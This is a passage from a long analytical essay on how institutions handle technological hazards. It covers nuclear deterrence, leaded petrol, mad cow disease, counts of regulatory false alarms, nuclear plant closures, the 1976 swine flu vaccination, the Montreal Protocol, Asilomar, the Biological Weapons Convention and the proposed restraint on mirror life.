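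Defenders can also argue that the bomb would have been built even if the United States had refused to build it. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* estimates that without the American project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, but he could not have known that in 1939. The decision to start was defensible on the evidence of the time, but continuing was harder to defend in late 1944, when the evidence had changed and nobody formally reconsidered.

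Critics of deterrence offer other explanations for the long peace, including the memory of the Second World War, growing trade and American dominance. Long gaps between great wars also sometimes happen by chance. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the peace would have to last at least another century before it stood out clearly from the earlier record. The near misses that Sagan found also suggest that the peace was partly luck.

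Even if nuclear deterrence prevents wars, whether it is worth the risk depends on how likely nuclear war is. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a world war that killed 60 million people, or 1.2 million expected deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons prevent all such wars, but that a nuclear war would kill two billion people. Deterrence then saves lives on average only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.06%. If the chance were 1%, nuclear war would kill an average of 20 million people a year.

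The 81 years since 1945 do not show which side of that line the world is on. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 95% if the yearly risk is 0.06% and 44% if it is 1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Someone already convinced of either view would have little reason to change their mind.

Historians can establish from documents what officials knew and which options they discussed, but not what would have happened if those officials had chosen differently. Comparing countries helps a little. Ord calls the wartime programmes "something of a natural experiment", because all five of the major powers he studied tried to build a bomb and only the United States succeeded before the war ended. Sweden and Switzerland debated building bombs in the 1950s and 1960s and decided the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Historians can learn from such comparisons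 what leads a country to build nuclear weapons or do without them. They can learn much less about whether deterrence between great powers works, because there has been only one period of it and it has not ended.

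## Ignored warnings and false alarms counted across many hazards

Researchers have to compare many hazards, rather than study the history of one weapon, to learn whether institutions more often ignore real dangers or act against imaginary ones. They have made such comparisons mostly for chemicals, food and medicine. The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, has published two large collections of cases, mostly of hazards on which officials acted too late. Critics of regulation have compiled lists of false alarms.

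### Hazards on which officials acted too late

The European Environment Agency's first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* appeared in 2001 with 14 case studies, including asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. The editors chose hazards that scientists by then understood well enough for specialists to judge how governments had handled them. According to the volume's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, each author described when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, the costs and benefits of their action or inaction, and what later decision-makers can learn from it. The agency's second volume, published in 2013, added more cases, including leaded petrol.

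In many of the 2001 cases, effective action came years or decades after the warning, and in some it came more than a century later. Between 1898 and the 1920s, British officials received clear warnings about asbestos and recommendations to study deaths among workers, but nobody began systematic monitoring. In the 1960s a British committee foresaw many of the problems that antibiotics in farm animals would cause by breeding resistant bacteria, but researchers did not follow up its concerns until the 1990s. The editors found that the necessary information had often existed, but the people in charge had not received it or had discounted it.

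The authors had the most trouble with the question about costs and benefits, and the volume gives no general answer to it. Its evidence that action came late is therefore more convincing than its evidence about the value of acting earlier.

The cases also can't be used to estimate how common such delays are, because the editors included only false negatives in the first volume. They asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hindsight can also bias the dating of the "first credible warning", since an official in the 1920s had to distinguish it from other warnings that came to nothing.

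### Leaded petrol from 1921 to 2021

Engineers at General Motors wanted to stop engine knock, in which petrol ignites too early and the engine loses power. In December 1921, at the company's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, they found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon prevented it. Kovarik (2005) points out in *ETHYL* that the engineers also knew of other additives, but lead was cheap and they expected to make more money from it.

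Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded petrol would probably hang in the air along busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors about the danger. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote the reply from Thomas Midgley, the chemist who ran the research. He said the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Sales of leaded petrol began in February 1923.

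General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve the bureau's drafts. In October 1924, before the results came out, lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey made dozens of workers severely ill, some of them violently insane, and five died within a week. Counts of total deaths at the three plants that handled the additive range from about 11 to 19. Days after the New Jersey poisonings, the bureau reported that the danger to the public seemed remote. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and an authority on lead poisoning, objected that the experimenters had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

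In May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference on the dispute. The companies' representatives argued that nothing could replace lead, although their own engineers had found alternatives. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. The following year the service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat, and sales resumed. That may have been a fair reading of the evidence about immediate harm, but a study lasting months could not detect the slow harm Henderson had warned about.

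For decades afterwards, almost all the research came from the industry and from scientists it paid. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, describes their leading figure, Robert Kehoe, as the industry's designated spokesman. Kehoe held that the body naturally contains some lead and tolerates it below a certain level. In the 1960s his main opponent, the geochemist Clair Patterson, argued that people's supposedly normal levels were far above natural ones. He and other independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their ancestors had before the industrial revolution, so the people Kehoe had used for comparison were contaminated too.

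In the 1970s American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if the fuel contains lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency also ordered cuts in the lead content of petrol on health grounds. The Oxford Lead Symposium recounts that companies challenged the order up to the Supreme Court and lost. National surveys from 1976 onwards recorded falling levels of lead in Americans' blood, and *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that the fall closely followed the decline of lead in petrol. The Nation estimated that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, although the number depends on what level counts as toxic.

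Leaded petrol was gone from the American market by 1986 and from most of the European market by about 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021. The first American reductions therefore came about 50 years after Clark's warning, and the last sale came 99 years after it. The 1926 decision would have been defensible if the government had then monitored for slow harm. The government's larger failure was to leave that research to the companies selling the product.

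### When nobody has looked for the harm

Needleman and Gee describe Midgley's letter as an example of treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm". These differ because a failure to find harm is informative only if someone has looked properly. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a product is dangerous. If a test that would detect the danger 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If nobody runs a test, there is also no evidence of harm, but the probability stays at 50%.

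The British government made this mistake with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, which vets identified in British cattle in 1986. Officials assumed that BSE came from scrapie, a sheep disease that seemed harmless to people, and that it would be harmless too. One government adviser privately admitted that the theory was largely guesswork. Ministers still told the public for a decade that BSE posed no threat to human health.

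Researchers could have tested much of this early. The government began studying whether cows passed BSE to their calves only in 1989, and the research eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether scrapie could infect cattle began only in 1996. According to the European Environment Agency, nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food supply. The most important measures to protect consumers came almost three years after the disease was discovered.

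In March 1996 British ministers announced that a new, fatal human brain disease had very probably come from eating contaminated food. The disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, far fewer than many scientists feared. But the government's advisers could not predict in 1996 whether deaths would number in the hundreds or the hundreds of thousands, so the low toll does not excuse the decision.

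### Checking the list of false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for the opposite error, false alarms, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had called over-regulation. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner list all 88 in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the agency's 2013 volume.

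They accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later science had to give at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. A media scare did not count, and neither did a decision to do more research. The 88 cases divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
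|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators took no action | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In one of the four accepted cases, the US government had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it wrongly expected a crop disease to be as destructive as the year before. The other three were the US swine flu vaccination of 1976, a 1977 rule requiring a cancer warning on saccharin, and American regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not in people. Neither the extra maize nor the vaccination restricted a technology, so only two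 of the 88 cases are false positives in the sense used here.

Many of the critics' examples deserved to be rejected, since they included the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But rejecting them does not show that genuine false alarms are rare. The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false positives but objected that Hansen and colleagues had called risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. He wrote that they had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and sometimes taken a statistical association as proof of causation. He concluded that such criteria could label even a non-existent risk as real.

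The 32 unresolved cases matter more to the total. If regulators had acted in all of them, the share of false positives would depend on how many of the products eventually prove harmless:

| Treatment of the 32 unresolved cases | False positives | Real risks | Share that are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 4 | 28 | 13% |
| All prove harmful | 4 | 60 | 6% |
| Half prove harmless | 20 | 44 | 31% |
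| All prove harmless | 36 | 28 | 56% |

The higher figures are overestimates, because regulators did little about some of these alarms, such as the one about mobile phones. But they acted strictly in some cases. The United States banned cyclamate, another artificial sweetener, in 1969 after experiments on rats, and still bans it, although the European Union allows it. Hansen and Tickner list cyclamate as unresolved, but someone who required strong evidence of harm before supporting a ban would probably list it with saccharin.

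Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, and they published the list so that others could repeat the exercise. They also conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. This does not follow from their count, even if the count is right. Suppose scientists raise alarms about 1,000 products, of which 100 are dangerous. Regulators are cautious about interfering, so they restrict only 30 of the dangerous products and 20 of the harmless ones. The result is 70 false negatives and only 20 false positives, though 40% of the restrictions were needless. If regulators then start acting on weaker evidence, they might restrict 80 dangerous products and 300 harmless ones, and false positives would outnumber false negatives by 15 to one.

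Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that false positives may be rare because regulators have focused on avoiding them. If so, the small number found under a system that demanded strong evidence is a poor guide to how many there would be under a system that demanded less.

### Unequal scrutiny of the evidence

*Asymmetric evaluations of scientific evidence indicating harm* (van Zwanenberg, Millstone and Livingston Ortolani, 2025) compares how regulators treated evidence for and against harm from the same product. It covers European and American assessments of a group of fungicides, a genetically modified maize, the sweetener aspartame and the weedkiller glyphosate.

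For two of the products, they could count how many studies the assessors accepted as reliable:

| Assessment | Accepted studies that found no harm | Accepted studies that suggested harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartame, European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), critics' count | 62 of 81 | 0 of 73 |
| The same assessment, EFSA's count | 51 of 78 | 21 of 37 |
| Glyphosate and genetic damage, German risk assessment institute | 57 of 60 | 1 of 49 |

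The aspartame figures are in dispute. Erik Millstone, one of the three researchers, produced the critics' count with another colleague, and they published their reasons for classifying each study. EFSA responded with very different totals. By its own count, it accepted 65% of the reassuring studies and 57% of the worrying ones, but it did not list the studies, so nobody can check which count is right. EFSA concluded in 2013 that aspartame is safe at the levels people consume.

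A regulator could have a good reason for rejecting more of the worrying studies than of the reassuring ones. A toxicologist who tests a harmless substance on animals for 12 independent effects, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Worrying results may also be more common in less careful work. In the glyphosate case, however, the German institute accepted all 16 of the peer-reviewed studies that found no genetic damage and none of the 48 that reported it. One section of its assessment was copied word for word from a submission by Monsanto, the manufacturer.

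The fungicide case shows more directly that assessors applied different standards to alarming and reassuring studies. In one experiment, 88% of the treated males and all the treated females of one mouse strain developed liver tumours, compared with 21% of untreated males and no untreated females. British government advisers said the increase was unlikely to be due to the chemical because such tumours are common in mice. Yet they accepted without comment a reassuring study that had used only ten rats in each group. Even if the chemical had raised the cancer rate from 10% to 60%, that study would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the increase.

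These results do not show that any of the four products is dangerous. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues chose the cases partly because they already knew them, so the results may not be typical. They accept that regulators may reasonably demand more evidence for one conclusion than for the other. For example, regulators require large trials to show that a drug is safe but will restrict it after one good study of side effects. The researchers object when regulators hide that choice by calling inconvenient studies unreliable.

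### The harm that caution can do

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He rejected the rule that nobody may try something new until they can prove it is harmless. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by trying things and correcting mistakes, so forbidding trials prevents this learning. New products often replace more dangerous ones, and growing wealth pays for hospitals and sturdier houses. Blocking a technology may therefore lead to deaths, although nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

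Wildavsky was a better theorist than judge of particular hazards. His later book *But Is It True?* (1995) is cited for seven of the 88 alleged false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner accepted none of the seven. Even if they misjudged some of them, the book was wrong to treat global warming as an exaggerated alarm. His theory also depends on people noticing their mistakes while they can still correct them, but leaded petrol was used for half a century before most of the people exposed to it learned that it was a mistake.

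Nuclear power gives his argument much stronger support, though not in the United States. Hansen and Tickner point out that the American industry began to decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although critics often blame the decline on fear after the accident. Borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly, and by late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine.

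The German government shut eight working nuclear reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what would have happened if the reactors closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Their 2019 draft put the cost at about $12 billion a year, including the cost of around 1,100 deaths from air pollution, and people still often quote those figures. The version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with deaths from pollution still making up most of it.

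Even the lower figure is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, eight reactors would have a 0.11% chance of such an accident each year. If an accident cost €500 billion, the expected loss would be about €0.55 billion a year, less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of the cost of closing the reactors. An accident would have to cost about €2.7 trillion for the expected loss to equal that estimate. German reactors may have been more or less safe than average, and the shutdown may have sped up the growth of wind and solar power, a benefit this comparison leaves out.

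Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012 and replaced much of their output with imported fossil fuels. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi reported in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021 that electricity prices rose, people used less power, and more of them died in very cold weather. Their 2019 draft estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. In 2023 Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that official campaigns to save electricity also increased deaths, especially on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Pausing the reactors for inspection after Fukushima was reasonable, but keeping them closed contributed to these deaths.

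These closures could not count as false positives under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because nuclear reactors do pose a risk. The definition therefore leaves out what may be the most harmful kind of excessive caution, in which a government reduces a real danger but creates a larger one.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and scientists had never seen a new strain appear without causing a major epidemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. He later said that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution".

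The rule that protection is worthwhile when *p* > *C*/*L* suggests that the gamble was defensible. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented losses of that size, the $135 million programme was worthwhile as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 2% for one as costly as 1957's, or 3.5% for one as costly as 1968's.

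The epidemic never came. By mid-December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials knew of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of those patients had died. The disease was much more common among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the compensation and legal costs probably about equalled the $100 million the federal government had spent directly on the programme.

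Ford's advisers handled the decision worse than the odds alone suggest. A member of the expert committee had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. The minutes record no real discussion of this, although some officials apparently talked about it during a break and thought distribution would take too long. Scientists who met Ford before his announcement felt he had already decided, and backed the programme unanimously. British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, but the programme went ahead. Storing the vaccine would also have been risky, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most people could be vaccinated, but the committee should have compared the two plans openly.

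### Which comparison survives

Comparing the late lessons with the four accepted false alarms does not show which error is more common. The agency's editors looked for real hazards that officials had neglected, while Hansen and colleagues looked for restrictions that critics had attacked, then applied a strict test of harmlessness. Neither group counted the real hazards that regulators stopped in time or the false alarms they rightly ignored, and without those numbers nobody can calculate how often regulators err.

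Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives may do less damage because governments can correct them quickly. Officials did see the swine flu mistake within a year, but the warning on saccharin lasted until 2000, the delay over irradiated food lasted about two decades, and Germany has not reopened its reactors. Leaded petrol does show, however, that harm from a widely used product can continue for decades when its makers control the research.

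Comparing how officials treat different studies within a single assessment gives stronger evidence of bias than comparing lists of ignored warnings and false alarms. When the same officials judge studies of the same product, neither the number of hazards in the world nor a critic's choice of examples can explain why they treat worrying studies differently from reassuring ones. The glyphosate and fungicide cases suggest that assessors of farm chemicals sometimes lean towards false negatives. This may not be true for technologies that people dread, and the reactor closures suggest a lean towards false alarms.

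A better count would start with hazards chosen without regard to how they turned out. Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did this when comparing European and American regulation of 100 risks, drawn at random from a list of nearly 3,000. Garnett and Parsons (2017) report in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* that the team found neither side consistently more precautionary. The comparison measured how strict the rules were but not whether they were right. Checking the same 100 risks against what scientists now know would give a much fairer estimate of both ignored warnings and false alarms, though some of the risks would still be unresolved.

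## Cases in which dangerous technologies were restrained

Explanations of disasters need testing on cases that ended better. If commercial interests, missing evidence and rivalry between states explain why leaded petrol stayed on sale and why governments failed to control atomic energy, those obstacles should have been weaker where people restrained a technology. Four cases allow a rough comparison: chlorofluorocarbons, recombinant DNA, biological weapons, and mirror life, a proposed kind of organism that nobody has yet made. Only the restriction of chlorofluorocarbons was a clear success, and it came late.

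### The Montreal Protocol

Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis that chlorine from these gases destroys ozone. Less ozone would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, called for more research, but it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

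Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and their makers could switch to pumps or other cheap propellants. Many consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no cheap alternative, and governments did not restrict them. By the mid-1980s these and other uses had grown enough to bring world production back almost to its 1974 peak. Both kinds of product used the same gases, and the evidence that those gases damaged the ozone layer applied equally to both, so the difference in treatment is good evidence that cheap substitutes make restraint more likely.

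The case against CFCs then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4%. DuPont had stopped looking for new refrigerants around 1980, since nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to cuts in CFCs.

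Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station was about a third thinner than in earlier decades. In September 1986 an alliance of American companies that made or used CFCs supported international limits, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The companies had reason to prefer a treaty to another American law, because a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. DuPont could afford the change, as CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

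Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, pushed for deep cuts in CFCs. The European Community, whose companies exported them, wanted much weaker limits. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave poor countries ten more years. Members also agreed to restrict trade in the gases with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these trade restrictions solved much of the free-riding problem, because once enough countries had joined, the rest lost more by staying out than by joining.

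DuPont was still years from having substitutes for CFCs when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, although people often attribute the treaty to the company having them ready. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The prospect of substitutes had made the company willing to accept limits, and the new evidence persuaded it to go further. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poor countries pay for the change. China and India, which had stayed out of the treaty, joined within two years.

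The benefits of the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, were unusually large compared with its costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting American emissions alone would still have brought benefits of about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives a century ahead, but even if the benefits were fifty times smaller, acting alone would have been worth the cost, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

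Compliance with the Montreal Protocol is easy to check because anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover fully until the 2060s, so the CFCs emitted in the thirteen years between the hypothesis that they destroy ozone and the treaty did lasting damage.

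### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists restrained themselves before anyone had observed harm. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some of them worried that a laboratory might accidentally create and release a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Sundaram (2023) writes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that, as far as anyone can tell, researchers complied.

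In February 1975 biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. After three days they agreed to resume most of them, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to keep postponing the most worrying kinds. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules on this model in June 1976.

Critics have objected that the scientists kept the decision to themselves. According to Sundaram, the meeting included about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists, who could not report freely while it was under way. The organisers left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner complained that they had turned the issue into a technical problem with a technical solution. Sundaram also suggests that the scientists may have acted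 so visibly to prevent stricter regulation.

The historian Luis Campos offers some support for that suspicion. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), he says that the participants began to set guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. Outsiders soon demanded a say anyway. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

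The feared risk proved small. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since Asilomar had endangered public health. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to regard it as a mistake. The restrictions were therefore at least partly a response to a false alarm, but that does not make them a poor decision. The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by about eight months, a very small loss in return for time to assess a danger that nobody had studied. The later safety record is much stronger evidence than a short run of shuttle flights, because laboratories did an enormous number of experiments while officials steadily relaxed the rules.

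Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists can give up something valuable. Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, no company yet sold a product made with the technique, and the scientists involved expected the work to resume.

### Biological weapons after 1969

Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. The United States had ended its programme on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review of the policy, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had lobbied Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser.

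American officials had largely practical reasons for ending the country's biological weapons program. Officers doubted that the weapons would work predictably in war, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so further development might mostly have helped poorer countries acquire a way to kill on a large scale. The United States therefore benefited from ending its program even if the Soviet Union did not end its own, and Nixon did not need to wait for a treaty or for proof of Soviet restraint.

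The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nearly every country has joined the convention, which imposes almost no intrusive controls. The earlier American plan for atomic energy would have imposed such controls, and it ended without an agreement.

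The Soviet government helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it from the start. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that did weapons research under civilian cover. The Soviet biological weapons programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some foreign scientists found this plausible for years, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation that disproved it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

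The lack of verification also made it hard to reassure the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In the models, this kind of mistrust keeps firms racing. But Soviet leaders might have continued even if they had been sure of American restraint, because they may have wanted a weapon their rival had given up.

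South Africa ran a secret biological weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspections might not have exposed such programmes, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Governments negotiated over an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought the system would miss cheats and reveal companies' secrets. Still, no government today openly claims to have biological weapons, while nine have nuclear ones. The convention may partly explain this, although states have also had less reason to want weapons that are so hard to control.

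### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life mostly uses only one form of each. Mirror organisms would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, so a mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory could cause fatal infections in many species and spread unchecked. Estimates suggest that scientists could make a mirror bacterium in about 10 to 30 years.

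Chemists briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but few people took it up. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. The foundation then awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million (Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*, 2025). John Glass, a biologist at the meeting, told Ornes that everybody had thought the idea was cool. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there to disagree. Chemists and biologists also knew little about each other's progress, and, as in the hidden-profile experiments, different people had different parts of the information needed to recognise the danger.

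Scientists recognized the possible danger of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, because a funder had paid someone to look for biological risks. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, began paying Kevin Esvelt of MIT to do this in 2019. In February 2022 he described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, and hoped to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him. A growing group then invited experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared a 2019 grant for work on mirror cells, was among those who changed their minds.

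*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024 by a group of 38 scientists, concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, whereas on the night before the *Challenger* launch, NASA's managers put it on the engineers who wanted to wait.

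Institutions responded quickly, but their responses were mostly not binding. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement at a second Asilomar meeting. Several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Tom Ireland, 2026) reports that UKRI, the British government's research funder, has only listed mirror biology among topics open to misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for an international forum to agree on red lines.

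The strongest step so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It also requires institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences to report dangerous research that others pay for. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write detailed guidance. Stopping such research at every American organisation would take a new law. Eleven days after the policy's date, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. They either overlooked the American policy or thought it too slight to count, since it mentions mirror organisms only in one sentence of a footnote. No ban binds every country, as researchers at the National University of Singapore point out in *Mirror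 life and why we should avoid creating it* (The Straits Times).

Some scientists doubt the danger. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas put them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Nobody can fully settle how dangerous a mirror organism would be without making one, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher, has proposed safe experiments on how immune systems would respond.

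Even people who doubt that mirror organisms are dangerous can support a ban on creating them. If creating one had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be about 80,000. Society would lose very little from a ban, because chemists could probably make useful mirror molecules without the organisms, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Scientists disagree much more about restricting earlier steps towards creating them, some of which could also lead to new medicines.

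Two of the scientists who warned about mirror life wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that they knew of nobody still trying to create it. They contrasted their early warning with the case of CFCs, where they said governments acted only after the ozone hole had appeared, though some governments had banned CFC sprays in the 1970s. They also argued that scientific self-restraint is not enough. A single laboratory that disagreed could go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues expect few reliable signs beforehand. Nobody can make the organism yet, so the restraint has not faced a serious test.

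### Conditions for restraint

The table compares the four cases with a failure, leaded petrol.

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Mirror life | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop | Few producers, many users | Few laboratories | Few governments | No known project | Few producers, many users |
| Cost of stopping | Low for sprays, higher for refrigeration | Months of delay | Low for the United States | Very low | Moderate |
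| Substitutes | Ready for sprays, years away for refrigeration | Safer versions of the experiments | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Chemical production of mirror molecules | Known from the start |
| Visible harm | From 1985 | None | Little | None | Mostly slow and hidden |
| Verification | Easy | Difficult | Very difficult | Difficult | Easy |
| Stakes | Large, commercial | Small at first | Military, but seen differently by each side | Small | Large, commercial |

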